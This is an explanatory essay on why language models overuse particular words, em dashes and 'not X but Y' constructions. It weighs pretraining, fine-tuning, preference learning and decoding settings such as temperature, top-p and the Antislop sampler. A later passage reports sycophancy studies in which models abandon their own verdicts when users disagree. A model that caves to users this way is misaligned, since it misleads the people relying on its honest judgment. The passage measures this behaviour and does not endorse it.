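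*Verbalized Sampling* describes a way to recover the variety that a model learned in pretraining, which is to ask for several answers with their probabilities. In the paper's example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee answered each time that the coffee had filed a police report because it got mugged. When asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it gave five different ones. In creative writing, such requests made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. Much of what the model learned in pretraining evidently remains after post-training. But the method might work just as well if something other than typicality bias had narrowed the answers, so its success is weak evidence that typicality bias was the cause.

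The formula also covers only preference learning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model's answers less or more varied than the text they are meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset.

### "Not this but that"

Some overused constructions are sentence patterns that can be filled with different words. Federico Boggia's *Artificial Epanorthosis* discusses one of them, epanorthosis, the classical name for a speaker's self-correction. One of its examples is "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Boggia attributes models' overuse of the figure mainly to the large amount of advertising and motivational writing on the web and to raters who reward confident phrasing. He adds that a model can't go back and delete a correction, as a human writer can, but he considers this a minor influence.

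To measure how often the figure appears, he had three Anthropic Claude models of different sizes write short texts in several genres and compared them with human writing. In speeches, the models used it 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for human orators. In informal answers to questions, the models used it 1.3 times per 10,000 words, compared with 8.2 for people. The rates were about the same in encyclopedia articles and journalism.

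This pattern counts against a general spillover from advertising, which should have raised the rate in encyclopedia articles and informal answers too. It fits better with a model that has learned which genres the figure belongs in and overuses it in some of them. But the evidence is weak. The differences for speeches and informal answers had *p*-values of 0.03 and 0.05, and Boggia acknowledges that neither would remain significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres. The human speeches were by people such as Jefferson and Lincoln, so the gap may partly reflect changes in oratory since their time.

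The detector's false positives are a bigger problem. When two annotators checked an Italian version, 82% of the phrases it found in model text were self-corrections, but only 17% of those in human text were. The rest were mostly ordinary contrasts. If the English detector made errors at the same rates, the corrected figures for speeches would be about 27 for the models and 2.5 for people, a much larger gap than reported. For informal answers, the figures would be about 1.1 and 1.4, and the models' apparent underuse would almost vanish.

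None of this tests the causal account. Boggia did not count the figure in web text or compare a base model with its instruct version, and all three models come from one company. Juzek and Ward's tentative conclusion about feedback concerned single words. Boggia extends it to a construction and says that this step is an inference.

Boggia also tried to remove the habit from a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in Italian. An early attempt using DPO on 570 preference pairs raised the rate from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. Supervised fine-tuning on 797 plainly worded answers later cut it from 75.4 to 1.7, so a small set of examples can override the habit, wherever it came from. But 1.7 is well below the human rate, which he puts at 12 to 14 for Italian argument and oratory. Applying the fine-tuning at three-quarters strength brought the rate in argumentative essays to 12.3.

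### The em dash

Several writers trace language models' overuse of em dashes to pretraining text, but they disagree about which text. Goedecke's *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?* attributes it to old books. He notes that GPT-3.5 didn't overuse the mark, while GPT-4o used about ten times as many. This is a good argument against explanations that would apply to all language models, such as the idea that models use dashes because a dash allows many possible continuations. He also rejects the idea that the habit came from raters' dialect, because dashes were rarer in a sample of Nigerian English than in English generally.

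Goedecke's own explanation is that, between the two models, AI companies scanned large numbers of printed books, many of them from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. He cites a study that found dash use peaked around 1860 at about 3.5 per 1,000 words, compared with 2.5 to 2.75 in recent decades.

That difference is too small to explain GPT-4o's tenfold increase over GPT-3.5, since a model trained only on books from 1860 would use perhaps 40% more dashes than a modern writer. The timing is also uncertain. Court filings show that Anthropic began scanning books in February 2024, but Goedecke doesn't know when OpenAI did. If OpenAI started in the same month, it would have had only about three months before announcing GPT-4o. He acknowledges that his account is largely speculation, and wonders why models that learned punctuation from old books don't otherwise write like *Moby-Dick*.

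*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) proposes that models' overuse of em dashes comes from markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text that is common on programming sites. Markdown uses hyphens and rows of dashes to separate items and sections. Freeburg argues that models learn to mark boundaries with dashes, and that the em dash survives in ordinary prose because it is also normal punctuation.

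To test this, he had twelve models write essays with and without an instruction to avoid markdown. GPT-4.1's rate fell only from 10.6 to 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words, which Freeburg takes as support. But Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 9.1 to 0.2, although the instruction didn't mention dashes. Both results fit the theory if post-training strengthened the habit in one model and made it easier to suppress in the other. Freeburg concedes that this flexibility makes the theory difficult to test.

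Freeburg's evidence from a base model is even weaker. Llama 3.1 8B produced four em dashes in 8,186 words before post-training and none afterwards. Freeburg treats the four as a sign that pretraining had given the model a tendency to use them. But the human essays he used for comparison averaged 3.23 per 1,000 words, or about 26 in a text of that length, so the base model used far fewer em dashes than people did.

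The differences between finished models are more informative. Without the instruction, rates ranged from zero for two Llama models to 10.6 for GPT-4.1, and the rate was only 1.4 for OpenAI's later GPT-5.4. If all these models were trained on similar web text, as Freeburg assumes, most of the variation must come from post-training. But companies don't publish their full training data, and Goedecke's theory depends on some models having been trained on different books.

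99% Invisible's *The Em Dash* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the podcaster Theo Von that the company had increased the use of em dashes to suit users' tastes, and that he now considered it excessive. If he remembered correctly, the preference for em dashes was initially intended, at least in ChatGPT, and only the excess was unintended. Pretraining would still have taught the model how to use them. The habit proved hard to undo. Lamba recalls in *The Optionality Trap* that Altman later announced as a "small-but-happy win" that ChatGPT would obey users who asked it to avoid em dashes.

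Register may explain why readers notice em dashes so easily. Most keyboards have no em dash key, as *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) points out, so people who type quickly seldom use one, while professional editors and typesetters use it freely. A model can produce it as easily as a comma. When a chatbot writes an email in the style of edited prose, punctuation that would be normal in a magazine may look odd. The same paper found that em dashes have become more common in medRxiv, a collection of medical preprints, since language models came into wide use, so newer base models may also pick up the habit there.

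## What decoding can and cannot do to word choice

Juzek and Ward listed temperature as a possible cause in 2024 but never varied it in their tests. *Artificial Epanorthosis* says they found no evidence that the decoding algorithm was responsible. That overstates their result, because Juzek and Ward's example of an algorithm that might matter was the one that splits text into tokens. Even without a test, the arithmetic of decoding limits how much of the overuse it can explain.

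### Choosing one verb

Suppose that after "This paper" a model gives "explores" a probability of 40%, "examines" 35% and "delves" 25%. For simplicity, each verb is one token and no other token is possible.

Greedy decoding would open every abstract with "explores", and plain sampling would use each verb as often as its probability indicates. Temperature, *T*, changes the probabilities before the draw by raising each one to the power 1/*T* and rescaling:

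*p*<sub>*T*</sub>(word) = *p*(word)<sup>1/*T*</sup> / (sum of *p*<sup>1/*T*</sup> over all words)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change. At 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the three probabilities become 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625. Dividing each by their sum, 0.345, gives about 46%, 36% and 18%. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p* and discards the rest. With top-p at 0.7, it keeps "explores" and "examines", which together have 75% of the probability. It discards "delves", and rescaling raises the other two to 53% and 47%. A related setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens.

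A repetition penalty makes tokens less likely if they have already appeared in the text. It changes a token's raw score, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(score). *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (Kim, Godiva and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard rule, taken from an earlier model called CTRL, which divides a positive score by the penalty and multiplies a negative one by it. If "explores" has already appeared in the abstract and has a score of 10, a penalty of 1.2 lowers its score to 8.3 and its probability to 11%.

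| Setting | explores | examines | delves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, temperature 1 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 46% | 36% | 18% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-p at 0.7 | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| Repetition penalty of 1.2 on "explores" | 11% | 52% | 37% |

### How much decoding can inflate a word

Lowering the temperature never raises a word's probability relative to that of a more likely word. "Delves" is initially 0.63 times as likely as "explores", and a temperature of 0.5 squares that ratio, to about 0.4. Top-p either leaves the ratio unchanged or removes the less likely word. If a model writes "delves" more often than "explores" under these settings, it must have given "delves" the higher probability in at least some of those sentences.

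At a single position, decoding can make a word with probability *p* at most 1/*p* times as likely, because no probability can exceed 100%. For the leading word, "explores", that limit is 2.5. The limit for top-p is usually much lower. Top-p keeps tokens whose combined probability is at least the threshold, so at a threshold of 0.95, no word can become more than 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely.

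Greedy decoding can make a word much more common when many words are plausible. If twenty verbs could open the abstract and "explores" were the most likely at only 6%, greedy decoding would choose it every time, making it almost seventeen times as common. A narrow lead can therefore become heavy overuse, but greedy decoding would make "delves" more common only if it were already the most likely verb.

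Some less common settings can change how words rank by probability. In the table, the repetition penalty moves "delves" ahead of "explores" because "explores" has already appeared. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called XTC, or Exclude Top Choices, which removes the likeliest tokens. If it removed "explores" and "examines", the probability of "delves" would rise from 25% to 100%, a fourfold increase that reaches the limit of 1/*p*.

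The limit also applies only to one position, with the preceding text held fixed. Decoding changes earlier words too, which affects the probabilities of later ones. A word's frequency over a whole text can therefore change by more than a factor of 1/*p*.

### Preferences that survive plain sampling

Plain sampling at a temperature of 1 draws words according to the model's probabilities. If the model still overuses a word, the preference lies in the model and its response to the prompt. Juzek and Ward's comparison of two Llama 2 versions supports this. The models only scored existing abstracts, so decoding can't explain why ChatGPT's prose was more predictable to the chat version.

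In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied why 14 language models give such a narrow range of answers. GPT-5.5, for example, repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city. To measure this exactly, they used tasks with a known set of valid answers, such as naming a random US state or writing a few random digits. All valid answers should be equally likely, but the models concentrated their probability on a few of them. Raising the temperature moved some probability to the neglected valid answers and much of it to invalid ones.

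Adding unsuitable tokens to the verb example shows why. Suppose the three verbs share 99% of the probability, in the same proportions as before, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the other 1%. At a temperature of 1.2, the chance of drawing an unsuitable token rises from 1% to about 8%, and at 1.5 to about 41%. Each of these tokens is still very unlikely, but there are so many that their combined probability grows quickly. At 1.5, "explores" is still 1.4 times as likely as "delves", compared with 1.6 times at the start, so the text becomes incoherent long before the verbs become equally common.

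Retraining can increase variety more than raising the temperature does. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to write more varied stories. Its stories at a temperature of 0.8 were more varied than the comparison model's at 1.2. The effect of temperature also depends on the prompt's format. In *The Price of Format* (2025), raising the temperature increased variety much less when the prompt used a full chat template, the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's, than when it used a simpler format.

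Low temperatures can narrow a model's vocabulary. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, took the prompts for 2,000 human texts in 11 domains and had the base version of Llama 3.2 3B write a text for each under 37 decoding settings. The table shows two of their measures. The first is how many words a stretch of text runs, on average, before the proportion of different words in it falls below 72%, so a higher number means a more varied vocabulary. The second is the chance that two words drawn at random from the text are the same.

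| Text | Length of stretch | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 94.6 | 0.66% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 28.2 | 0.96% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 38.5 | 0.87% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 121.4 | 0.57% |
| Temperature 1.1 | 684.8 | 0.22% |
| Top-p at 0.7 | 36.6 | 0.87% |
| Top-p at 0.95 | 83.7 | 0.67% |
| Repetition penalty of 1.05 | 428.2 | 0.31% |

At a temperature of 1, the base model's variety was fairly close to people's. At 0.5 it was much lower. At 1.1 and above, the model began to produce nonsense, which counts as variety because it rarely repeats. Even a mild repetition penalty raised the first measure to more than four times the human figure.

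This was one small base model, and chatbots may respond differently. Milička and colleagues compared temperatures of 0 and 1 in their collection of English and Czech texts. Vocabulary was at least as varied at 1 as at 0 for every model except DeepSeek's in Czech. But several of Anthropic's models had vocabulary about as varied as that of human writers at both temperatures, so greedy decoding doesn't always narrow a model's vocabulary.

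These measures don't record which words a model uses. An abstract can have a varied vocabulary and still open with "delves". A more direct test would count "delves" and "underscore" in one model's abstracts at several temperatures and check whether the model still overuses them at a temperature of 1.

### When training looks like a lower temperature

Training can also sharpen a model's probabilities, so a narrow choice of words doesn't always come from the decoding settings. If raters favour familiar text, preference learning raises the base model's probability for each answer to a power greater than 1. Zhang and colleagues point out in *Verbalized Sampling* that, among equally useful answers, this works like lowering the temperature, with an exponent of 2 corresponding to a temperature of 0.5.

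If the whole answer is a single verb, lowering the temperature and preference learning can have the same effect. A base model with the probabilities above would choose "explores", "examines" and "delves" 46%, 36% and 18% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. After preference learning with an exponent of 2, the model would give the same percentages under plain sampling, so someone who saw only the answers could not tell which method had been used.

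A low temperature and typicality bias can affect longer answers differently, because a low temperature sharpens the probabilities for each token separately, while typicality bias sharpens the probabilities of whole answers. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) shows that sharpening whole answers favours tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations.

Suppose a model picks a verb and then an ending, which gives ten possible sentences. Four use "explores" and have a probability of 10% each, five use "examines" at 7% each, and one uses "delves" at 25%. Squaring these probabilities, rescaling them and adding them up for each verb gives "explores" about 31%, "examines" 19% and "delves" 49%. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to the verb would instead cut "delves" from 25% to 18%.

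Typicality bias can therefore raise a word above a likelier alternative if the text that follows it is more predictable. We concluded earlier that this bias helps "delves" only where the base model already prefers it, which holds if the rest of the answer is equally predictable after either verb. That condition is probably close to true in real abstracts, where "delves" determines little beyond the next word, "into".

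### Repetition within a text

Once a word has appeared in a text, a language model usually becomes more likely to use it again. Early work on this effect concerned models that got stuck in loops. Holtzman and colleagues (2020) showed that choosing the most probable text can produce bland, repetitive prose. Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, found that sentences with a high initial probability were the most likely to repeat. Greedy decoding selects such sentences, which makes loops more likely. According to *Penalty Decoding* (2023), random sampling greatly weakens the effect.

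Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, measured how much repeating a sentence can raise its probability. When they repeated "Answer is A" in the input to an early Llama model, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten repetitions greatly increased a sentence's probability in every model they tested, up to 65 billion parameters, even when the sentence was a string of random tokens.

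Models probably learn to repeat words from ordinary writing. Yan and colleagues counted words in English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. For example, an article about goblins uses the word "goblin" many times. A model that predicts text well has to reproduce this pattern, so some repetition is a sign of accurate imitation.

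In 2026, Kim and colleagues found the same tendency in two models that listen and speak at the same time. They inserted the word "purple" into the models' recent speech, where it had not appeared before. The more times they inserted it, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds. When the models fell into loops on their own, they mostly repeated short, common words such as "of", "then" and "yeah".

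This effect can turn one "delves" into several in the same text and so raise its frequency per million words. A user who pastes in a draft containing the word may also get it back more often. But repetition can't explain the first use, or why the word appears in thousands of separately written abstracts.

### Decoding in the Florida State measurements

The Lexical Alignment Score uses greedy decoding, which makes the results easy to reproduce but shows only the model's top-ranked words. To prevent loops, Juzek and colleagues also blocked any four-token sequence from repeating. *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias* (Ming, Hernandez and Juzek, 2026), a companion study, used the same settings. Both studies capped continuations at 200 tokens and blocked the end-of-text token until a model had generated at least 120.

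Greedy decoding probably exaggerates the base models' overuse of stock words such as "suggest". If a model gives "suggest" a 40% chance after "These results" and the nearest alternative 30%, greedy decoding will choose "suggest" every time. A word that is often a close second will rarely appear, even if the model gives it far more probability than its frequency in human writing would justify. This may be another reason rarer words such as "delve" are missing from the top of the rankings.

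Switching from sampling to greedy decoding may change an instruct model's text less than its base model's, because post-training often concentrates a model's probabilities on fewer options. If so, greedy decoding would inflate the base model's use of stock phrases more, and comparing the two models' greedy outputs would understate how much post-training increased that use.

The ban on repeated sequences, by contrast, pushes towards variety. People do repeat themselves when they write, and 1.10% of four-token sequences were repeats in the Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues used. Suppose a continuation has already used the phrase "patients with heart failure", and each of its words is one token. The next time the model writes "patients with heart", it has to follow with something other than "failure". In common software for such models, the ban also covers the prompt, so a continuation could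 not reuse a four-token phrase from the first half of the abstract, although the human author could.

The minimum length may also have added some of the overused words. If a model would have stopped after 90 tokens, blocking the end marker forces it to write another 30, perhaps adding a sentence about what the findings suggest. "Further", "research" and "could", all among the words that instruct models overuse most, would fit well in such a sentence. This is a guess, but a rerun without the minimum length could test it.

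The researchers varied the windows they took from each text, but neither study repeated the generation step with sampling. The broad pattern may well hold under sampling, since both versions of each model used the same decoding method. But the scores for single words come from greedy decoding and may be quite different for a chatbot that samples.

### Suppressing a word at generation time

Developers can also use decoding to remove a word that a model overuses. The simplest method lowers a token's score so far that the model never chooses it. But many words consist of several tokens. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which a model might split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" would also ban every other word that starts with that token. When they banned a list of 8,000 overused words and phrases in this way, the writing quality of Google's Gemma 3 12B fell from 68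 to 28 on a scale of 100.

The Antislop Sampler acts only after a banned word or phrase has appeared in full. It then goes back to the first token, multiplies that token's probability by 10<sup>−10*s*</sup>, where *s* is a strength between 0 and 1, and draws again. A filter also removes any token much less likely than the most likely one.

With *s* at 0.2, the multiplier is one hundredth. In the verb example, "delves" would fall from 25% to 0.25%, and a filter that drops words below a tenth of the most likely word's probability would then remove it. That leaves "explores" at 53% and "examines" at 47%, the same result as top-p at 0.7. The method still allows a banned word when there is no good alternative. If a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, "tapestry" might start at 99% and the next candidate, "mural", at 0.05%. Even after the reduction, "tapestry" is about twenty times as likely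 as "mural", so the filter removes "mural" and the essay can mention tapestries.

Paech and colleagues tested the sampler on 1,000 creative-writing prompts. At full strength, it removed every pattern on their lists, and the quality score rose slightly. With *s* at 0.4, it removed about 90% of them in ordinary writing but still allowed a phrase that the prompt explicitly requested. It can also block sentence patterns, and it eliminated "not X, but Y" constructions from a small Qwen model's output. The quality scores came from GPT-5, not human readers. Going back so often slowed generation by 69% with a list of 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

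Repetition penalties take less compute, but they only affect words that have already appeared in the same text. The name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as common in Gemma's stories as in human writing. A repetition penalty might stop the model from repeating the name within a story, where it is needed to refer to the heroine, but it would not stop the model from using the name again in the next story.

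Penalties can have side effects because the probability they take from one token goes to others. In the speech models, penalising recent words would have made silence more likely, so Kim and colleagues raised the scores of all words to compensate. They also changed the models' memory. Together, the penalty and the memory change reduced the share of conversations that fell into repetition from 65% to 0% for one model and from 90% to 2.5% for the other, but these figures don't show how much the penalty contributed.

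A prompt instruction, by contrast, changes the model's probabilities and leaves the decoding rule alone. In Boggia's Italian tests for *Artificial Epanorthosis*, a one-line instruction reduced self-correcting figures of speech by between half and almost three-quarters. OpenAI relied on a similar instruction to keep Codex from mentioning goblins. But Paech and colleagues warn that telling a model to avoid a list of words has limited effect and can backfire, because the instruction puts those words into the text that the model is continuing.

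A successful ban doesn't show that decoding caused the overuse. Every word the reader sees goes through decoding, so blocking "delves" there works equally well whether the preference came from raters, reused answers or pretraining text. The ban also leaves the preference in place, because the sampler doesn't change Gemma's weights, and "Elara" returns when someone switches the sampler off.

Paech and colleagues also suppressed the same patterns by training. Using examples collected by the sampler, they taught Gemma to prefer several alternatives to the first token of each banned phrase. This removed 83–92% of the patterns, depending on the length of the ban list, and barely changed the quality score. Because the sampler and training both suppressed the patterns, the success of either method doesn't show what caused them.

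## Telling the sources apart

Pretraining, fine-tuning examples, rewards and decoding can each make a chatbot more likely to write "underscores". To find out which did, researchers can compare a model before and after post-training, count words after each training stage, search the training data, or retrain the model with one part of the process changed. The later tests in this list give stronger evidence but need more access to how the model was made. Outsiders can't run any of them on a current version of ChatGPT, so most of the evidence comes from open models.

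### Base model against instruct model

If a base model and its instruct version overuse a word equally, post-training is unlikely to be the cause. If only the instruct version overuses it, and both versions did the same task, something after pretraining made the word more common.

Juzek and Ward scored how predictable human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites were to Llama 2 before and after post-training, with lower scores meaning more predictable text. Post-training lowered the score for the human abstracts from 1.616 to 1.051, a drop of 35%, and the score for the rewrites from 1.633 to 0.886. A 35% drop would have lowered the rewrites' score only to about 1.06. The larger drop suggests that post-training moved Llama 2 towards ChatGPT's style in particular, even though a different company trained ChatGPT. The results for Llama 3 were similar.

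Word counts can identify the words that changed. In the 2025 study of Llama 3.2, where "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words, Juzek and Ward also checked a list of 32 words that earlier research had linked to AI writing. The list has only about 25 different words, because it includes four forms of "delve" and three of "underscore", but 28 of the 32 were more common after post-training.

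These comparisons make it unlikely that pretraining is the whole explanation, but they can't rule out that it contributed. Post-training may have amplified a small preference that the base model already had.

### The Triangulated Preference Shift

A word can become more common after post-training without being overused, if the base model used it less than people do. The base model may also overuse a word just as much as the instruct model does, as with "suggest". Juzek and colleagues designed the Triangulated Preference Shift to pick out words that the instruct model overuses but the base model does not.

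It uses the share of 50-token windows that contain a word in human text (*H*), the base model's text (*B*) and the instruct model's text (*I*):

shift = min(*I* − *H*, *I* − *B*) − max(0, *B* − *H*)

The shift is the smaller of the instruct model's two leads, one over people and one over the base model, minus any lead the base model already had over people. In the researchers' example, a word appears in 10% of human windows, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the instruct model's. The instruct model's leads are 0.10 over people and 0.08 over the base model. The base model's lead over people is 0.02, so the shift is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06.

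The base model's lead of 0.02 counts against the word twice. It has already reduced the first term from 0.10 to 0.08, and the formula then subtracts it again. Whenever the base model overuses a word, the formula simplifies to

shift = (*I* − *H*) − 2(*B* − *H*)

so the score is positive only if post-training has more than doubled the overuse. If the base model had used the word in 18% of windows, the score would be 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06, even though the instruct model used the word more than the base model did. The score is also cautious when the base model underuses a word. If the shares were 10% for people, 4% for the base model and 12% for the instruct model, the word would have become three times as common in post-training, but its score would be only 0.02.

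A high score is therefore good evidence of a change after pretraining, but a low score doesn't rule out an effect from post-training. "Highlight" has an average shift of 0.057, almost as large as its overuse of 0.059, while "finding" has a shift of 0.055 and an overuse of 0.080. "Suggest", which base and instruct models overuse about equally, has a shift of roughly −0.10. Small differences between the published figures mean little. In the same texts, a word's shift can't exceed its overuse, yet the "to" of infinitives has an average shift of 0.130 and an average overuse of 0.123. This is probably because the researchers dropped an abstract whenever one of the texts being compared was too short, so the two scores cover slightly different sets of abstracts.

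To compare model families, Ming and colleagues scored each model's whole output by the shifts of its words, then divided the instruct model's score by the base model's. The ratio was 1.73 for Falcon-3, 1.42 for OLMo-2, 1.41 for Gemma-3 and 1.19 for Llama-3.1. It was above 1 in all six families, which is almost guaranteed because a word gets a positive score only if it is more common in the instruct model's text. The differences between families are more informative. Llama has the smallest ratio of these four, so the earlier studies, which relied on Llama, may have understated how much post-training changes vocabulary in other models.

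Ming and colleagues also looked up the words' origins. In most model families and word classes, post-training moved models away from Germanic words and towards words of French or Latin origin, such as "nuanced" and "enhance". They suggest that this may be a shift towards prestigious language. That would fit the idea that hurried raters take elaborate vocabulary as a sign of competence, but fine-tuning examples in a formal style could produce the same shift.

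The score is less specific than its name suggests. Ming and colleagues use "preference learning" for everything developers do after pretraining to bring a model into line with human expectations, and they acknowledge that the score can't separate the effects of fine-tuning on examples from those of training on preferences. If "highlight" became common because it appeared often in the fine-tuning examples, its score would be just as high.

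The two versions of each model also received different prompts. The base models got half an abstract as plain text, while the instruct models got it in a user's message, after a system message telling them to reply only with the continuation. Some of the shift may come from this conversational format. In the 2025 study, both versions of Llama received the same instruction to continue an academic article, but the task still differed slightly because a base model treats an instruction as more text to continue. Testing the instruct models on the plain half-abstracts too would show how much the format matters.

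### Checkpoints after each stage

Ai2, the research institute that develops the OLMo models, publishes its training data, recipes and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from between the training stages (Ai2, 2026). Researchers can use these to check whether a habit appeared during supervised fine-tuning, preference learning or a later stage.

The method works best when models share a starting point but differ in their training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared three versions of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3. Think and Instruct both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The researchers had each checkpoint write 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed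 in meaning. The table shows how much this variety changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed almost a quarter of the original variety in the Instruct version but had little effect in the Think version, so someone who had studied only Think would have concluded that DPO hardly matters. The training methods were the same, so Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Think's fine-tuning examples came from only two teacher models, whereas Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. The comparison is imperfect because the Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some of the variety that Think had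 lost.

If word preferences behave the same way, no single training stage causes overuse in every model. Differences between training recipes could then be another reason Parikh's results and Juzek and Ward's pointed to different stages.

The diversity results can't be used to locate a favoured word, because the loss was in meaning, not vocabulary. In story writing, the Think version's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A model can tell much the same story sixteen times in different words, and it can also use "underscores" in sixteen unrelated answers.

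Two studies of sycophancy show other ways a result can mislead. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 on three benchmarks after each training stage. In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned model's score was at least 92% of its score after preference learning. Preference learning raised the score in only four comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference learning is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

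The 92% figure sometimes understates the importance of preference learning. On a test of agreement with users' opinions, Tülu 3 scored 72.1% as a base model, 84.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 92.0% after preference learning and 93.5% at the end. The score after fine-tuning was 92% of the score after preference learning, but the base model had already reached most of that score. Preference learning added 7.2 of the 21.4 points gained after pretraining, or about a third. On the same test, OLMo 3's largest gain, 11.7 points, came in the last stage, which used automatically checked rewards, so a comparison of only supervised fine-tuning and preference learning would miss it.

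*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 30 models through 741 checkpoints. Each checkpoint was given a short moral account and a verdict presented as the assistant's own, and then the user either disagreed or made a neutral remark. At the end of OLMo 3's first phase of pretraining, disagreement made the model 24 percentage points more likely to abandon the verdict than a neutral remark did. After 2,000 steps of the next phase, which added instruction data but still came before what developers call post-training, the figure was 59 points.

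A base model may already have learned from chat-style text. If that text favoured "highlight", the base model would overuse the word, and the Triangulated Preference Shift would subtract that overuse twice. Researchers would then wrongly attribute the preference to ordinary web text.

Huang and Cai also separated how often a model gives way under pressure from which questions it gives way on. They tried to predict which questions each finished model would give way on, after allowing for how it answered without pressure. For the eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3, predicting from its own checkpoint after preference learning removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting from a model trained from the same base by a different route removed only 19%. Two models could likewise use "underscore" equally often overall, one mostly in abstracts and the other mostly in emails, so a useful study of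 word use would count words separately for each kind of request at every training stage.

Stages can also differ in influence and work against each other. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning was the dominant influence on the values that Llama 3 and Qwen3 express. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values in OLMo 3 became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during DPO. Comparing the base and final models would show only the net change, so a word whose use tripled in one stage and fell by two-thirds in the next would seem unaffected.

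### Stage-by-stage evidence about wording

The closest study of a phrase is *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026), which examines the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y*, or "not X, but Y". The researchers gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to 12 checkpoints from five families of open models. In all five families, the construction was more common in the fine-tuned checkpoints than in the base checkpoints. Two of the families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, also had DPO checkpoints, where it was more common still. The direction was the same when the researchers compared only prompts that both checkpoints had answered.

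But a model can use the construction more often after training and still use it less than people do. Ten of the 12 checkpoints used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, while it appeared 0.94 times in the human texts. Five commercial models used it between 2.4 and 8.7 times. The open models show whether post-training raises or lowers the rate, but most never reached the human rate, so they can't show why the commercial models' rate is so high. The comparison with human texts is also rougher than the one between checkpoints, because the human texts were written for different prompts.

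In English, Zamaraeva and colleagues found that Tülu 3's use of "rather than" fell by half during preference learning. The two results concern different phrases in different languages, so they don't contradict each other, but together they are a good reason not to assume that preference learning makes every contrastive phrase more common.

Single words have received less attention. Parikh's stage-by-stage results come from one-word replies, and nobody appears to have published counts of "delve", "underscore" or "highlight" in ordinary prose after each stage. The study wouldn't be hard to do with OLMo 2, one of the six model families that Juzek and colleagues tested. Its intermediate checkpoints are public, so researchers could give them the same half-abstracts and calculate the same scores. If the use of "highlight" rose mainly at supervised fine-tuning, that would be evidence against the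 usual explanation that raters' feedback causes the overuse, at least for that model.

Even then, the study would show when the word became more common but not why. Fine-tuning can involve many datasets, and preference training involves the judgements, the answers being judged and the training algorithm, so any of these could be the cause.

### Searching the preference data

Preference data come in pairs, so the most direct search is to count how often a word appears in the chosen and the rejected answers. Meta does this routinely for the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes comparing chosen with rejected answers on features such as the number of emojis or whether an answer contains a phrase like "I feel like...". Meta then tracks the same features in the model's output after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and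 reinforcement learning.

Meta also has a reward model choose the best of several answers to a user's message, and later trains on that answer if it scores high enough. Nie and colleagues check whether the accepted answers contain a feature more often than the rejected ones. This second comparison matters because a phrase can spread through reused answers even if nothing in the pairs favours it. However, the team can only track features that someone has thought of.

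Peng and colleagues searched public preference data for the Mandarin construction. The share of answers containing it was 14.7% higher among chosen answers than among rejected ones in Tülu 3's data, and 26.5% higher in OLMo 2's. These differences are relative, so if 2% of rejected answers contained the construction, about 2.3% of chosen answers would in Tülu 3's data and about 2.5% in OLMo 2's. Someone reading the data could easily miss such small imbalances, but the mathematics of preference learning shows how they could grow.

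As with "rather than", the imbalance could reflect the length or quality of the answers, not their wording. Peng and colleagues found that the construction was also more frequent relative to length in the parts of the data with Chinese text, so length doesn't fully explain the imbalance.

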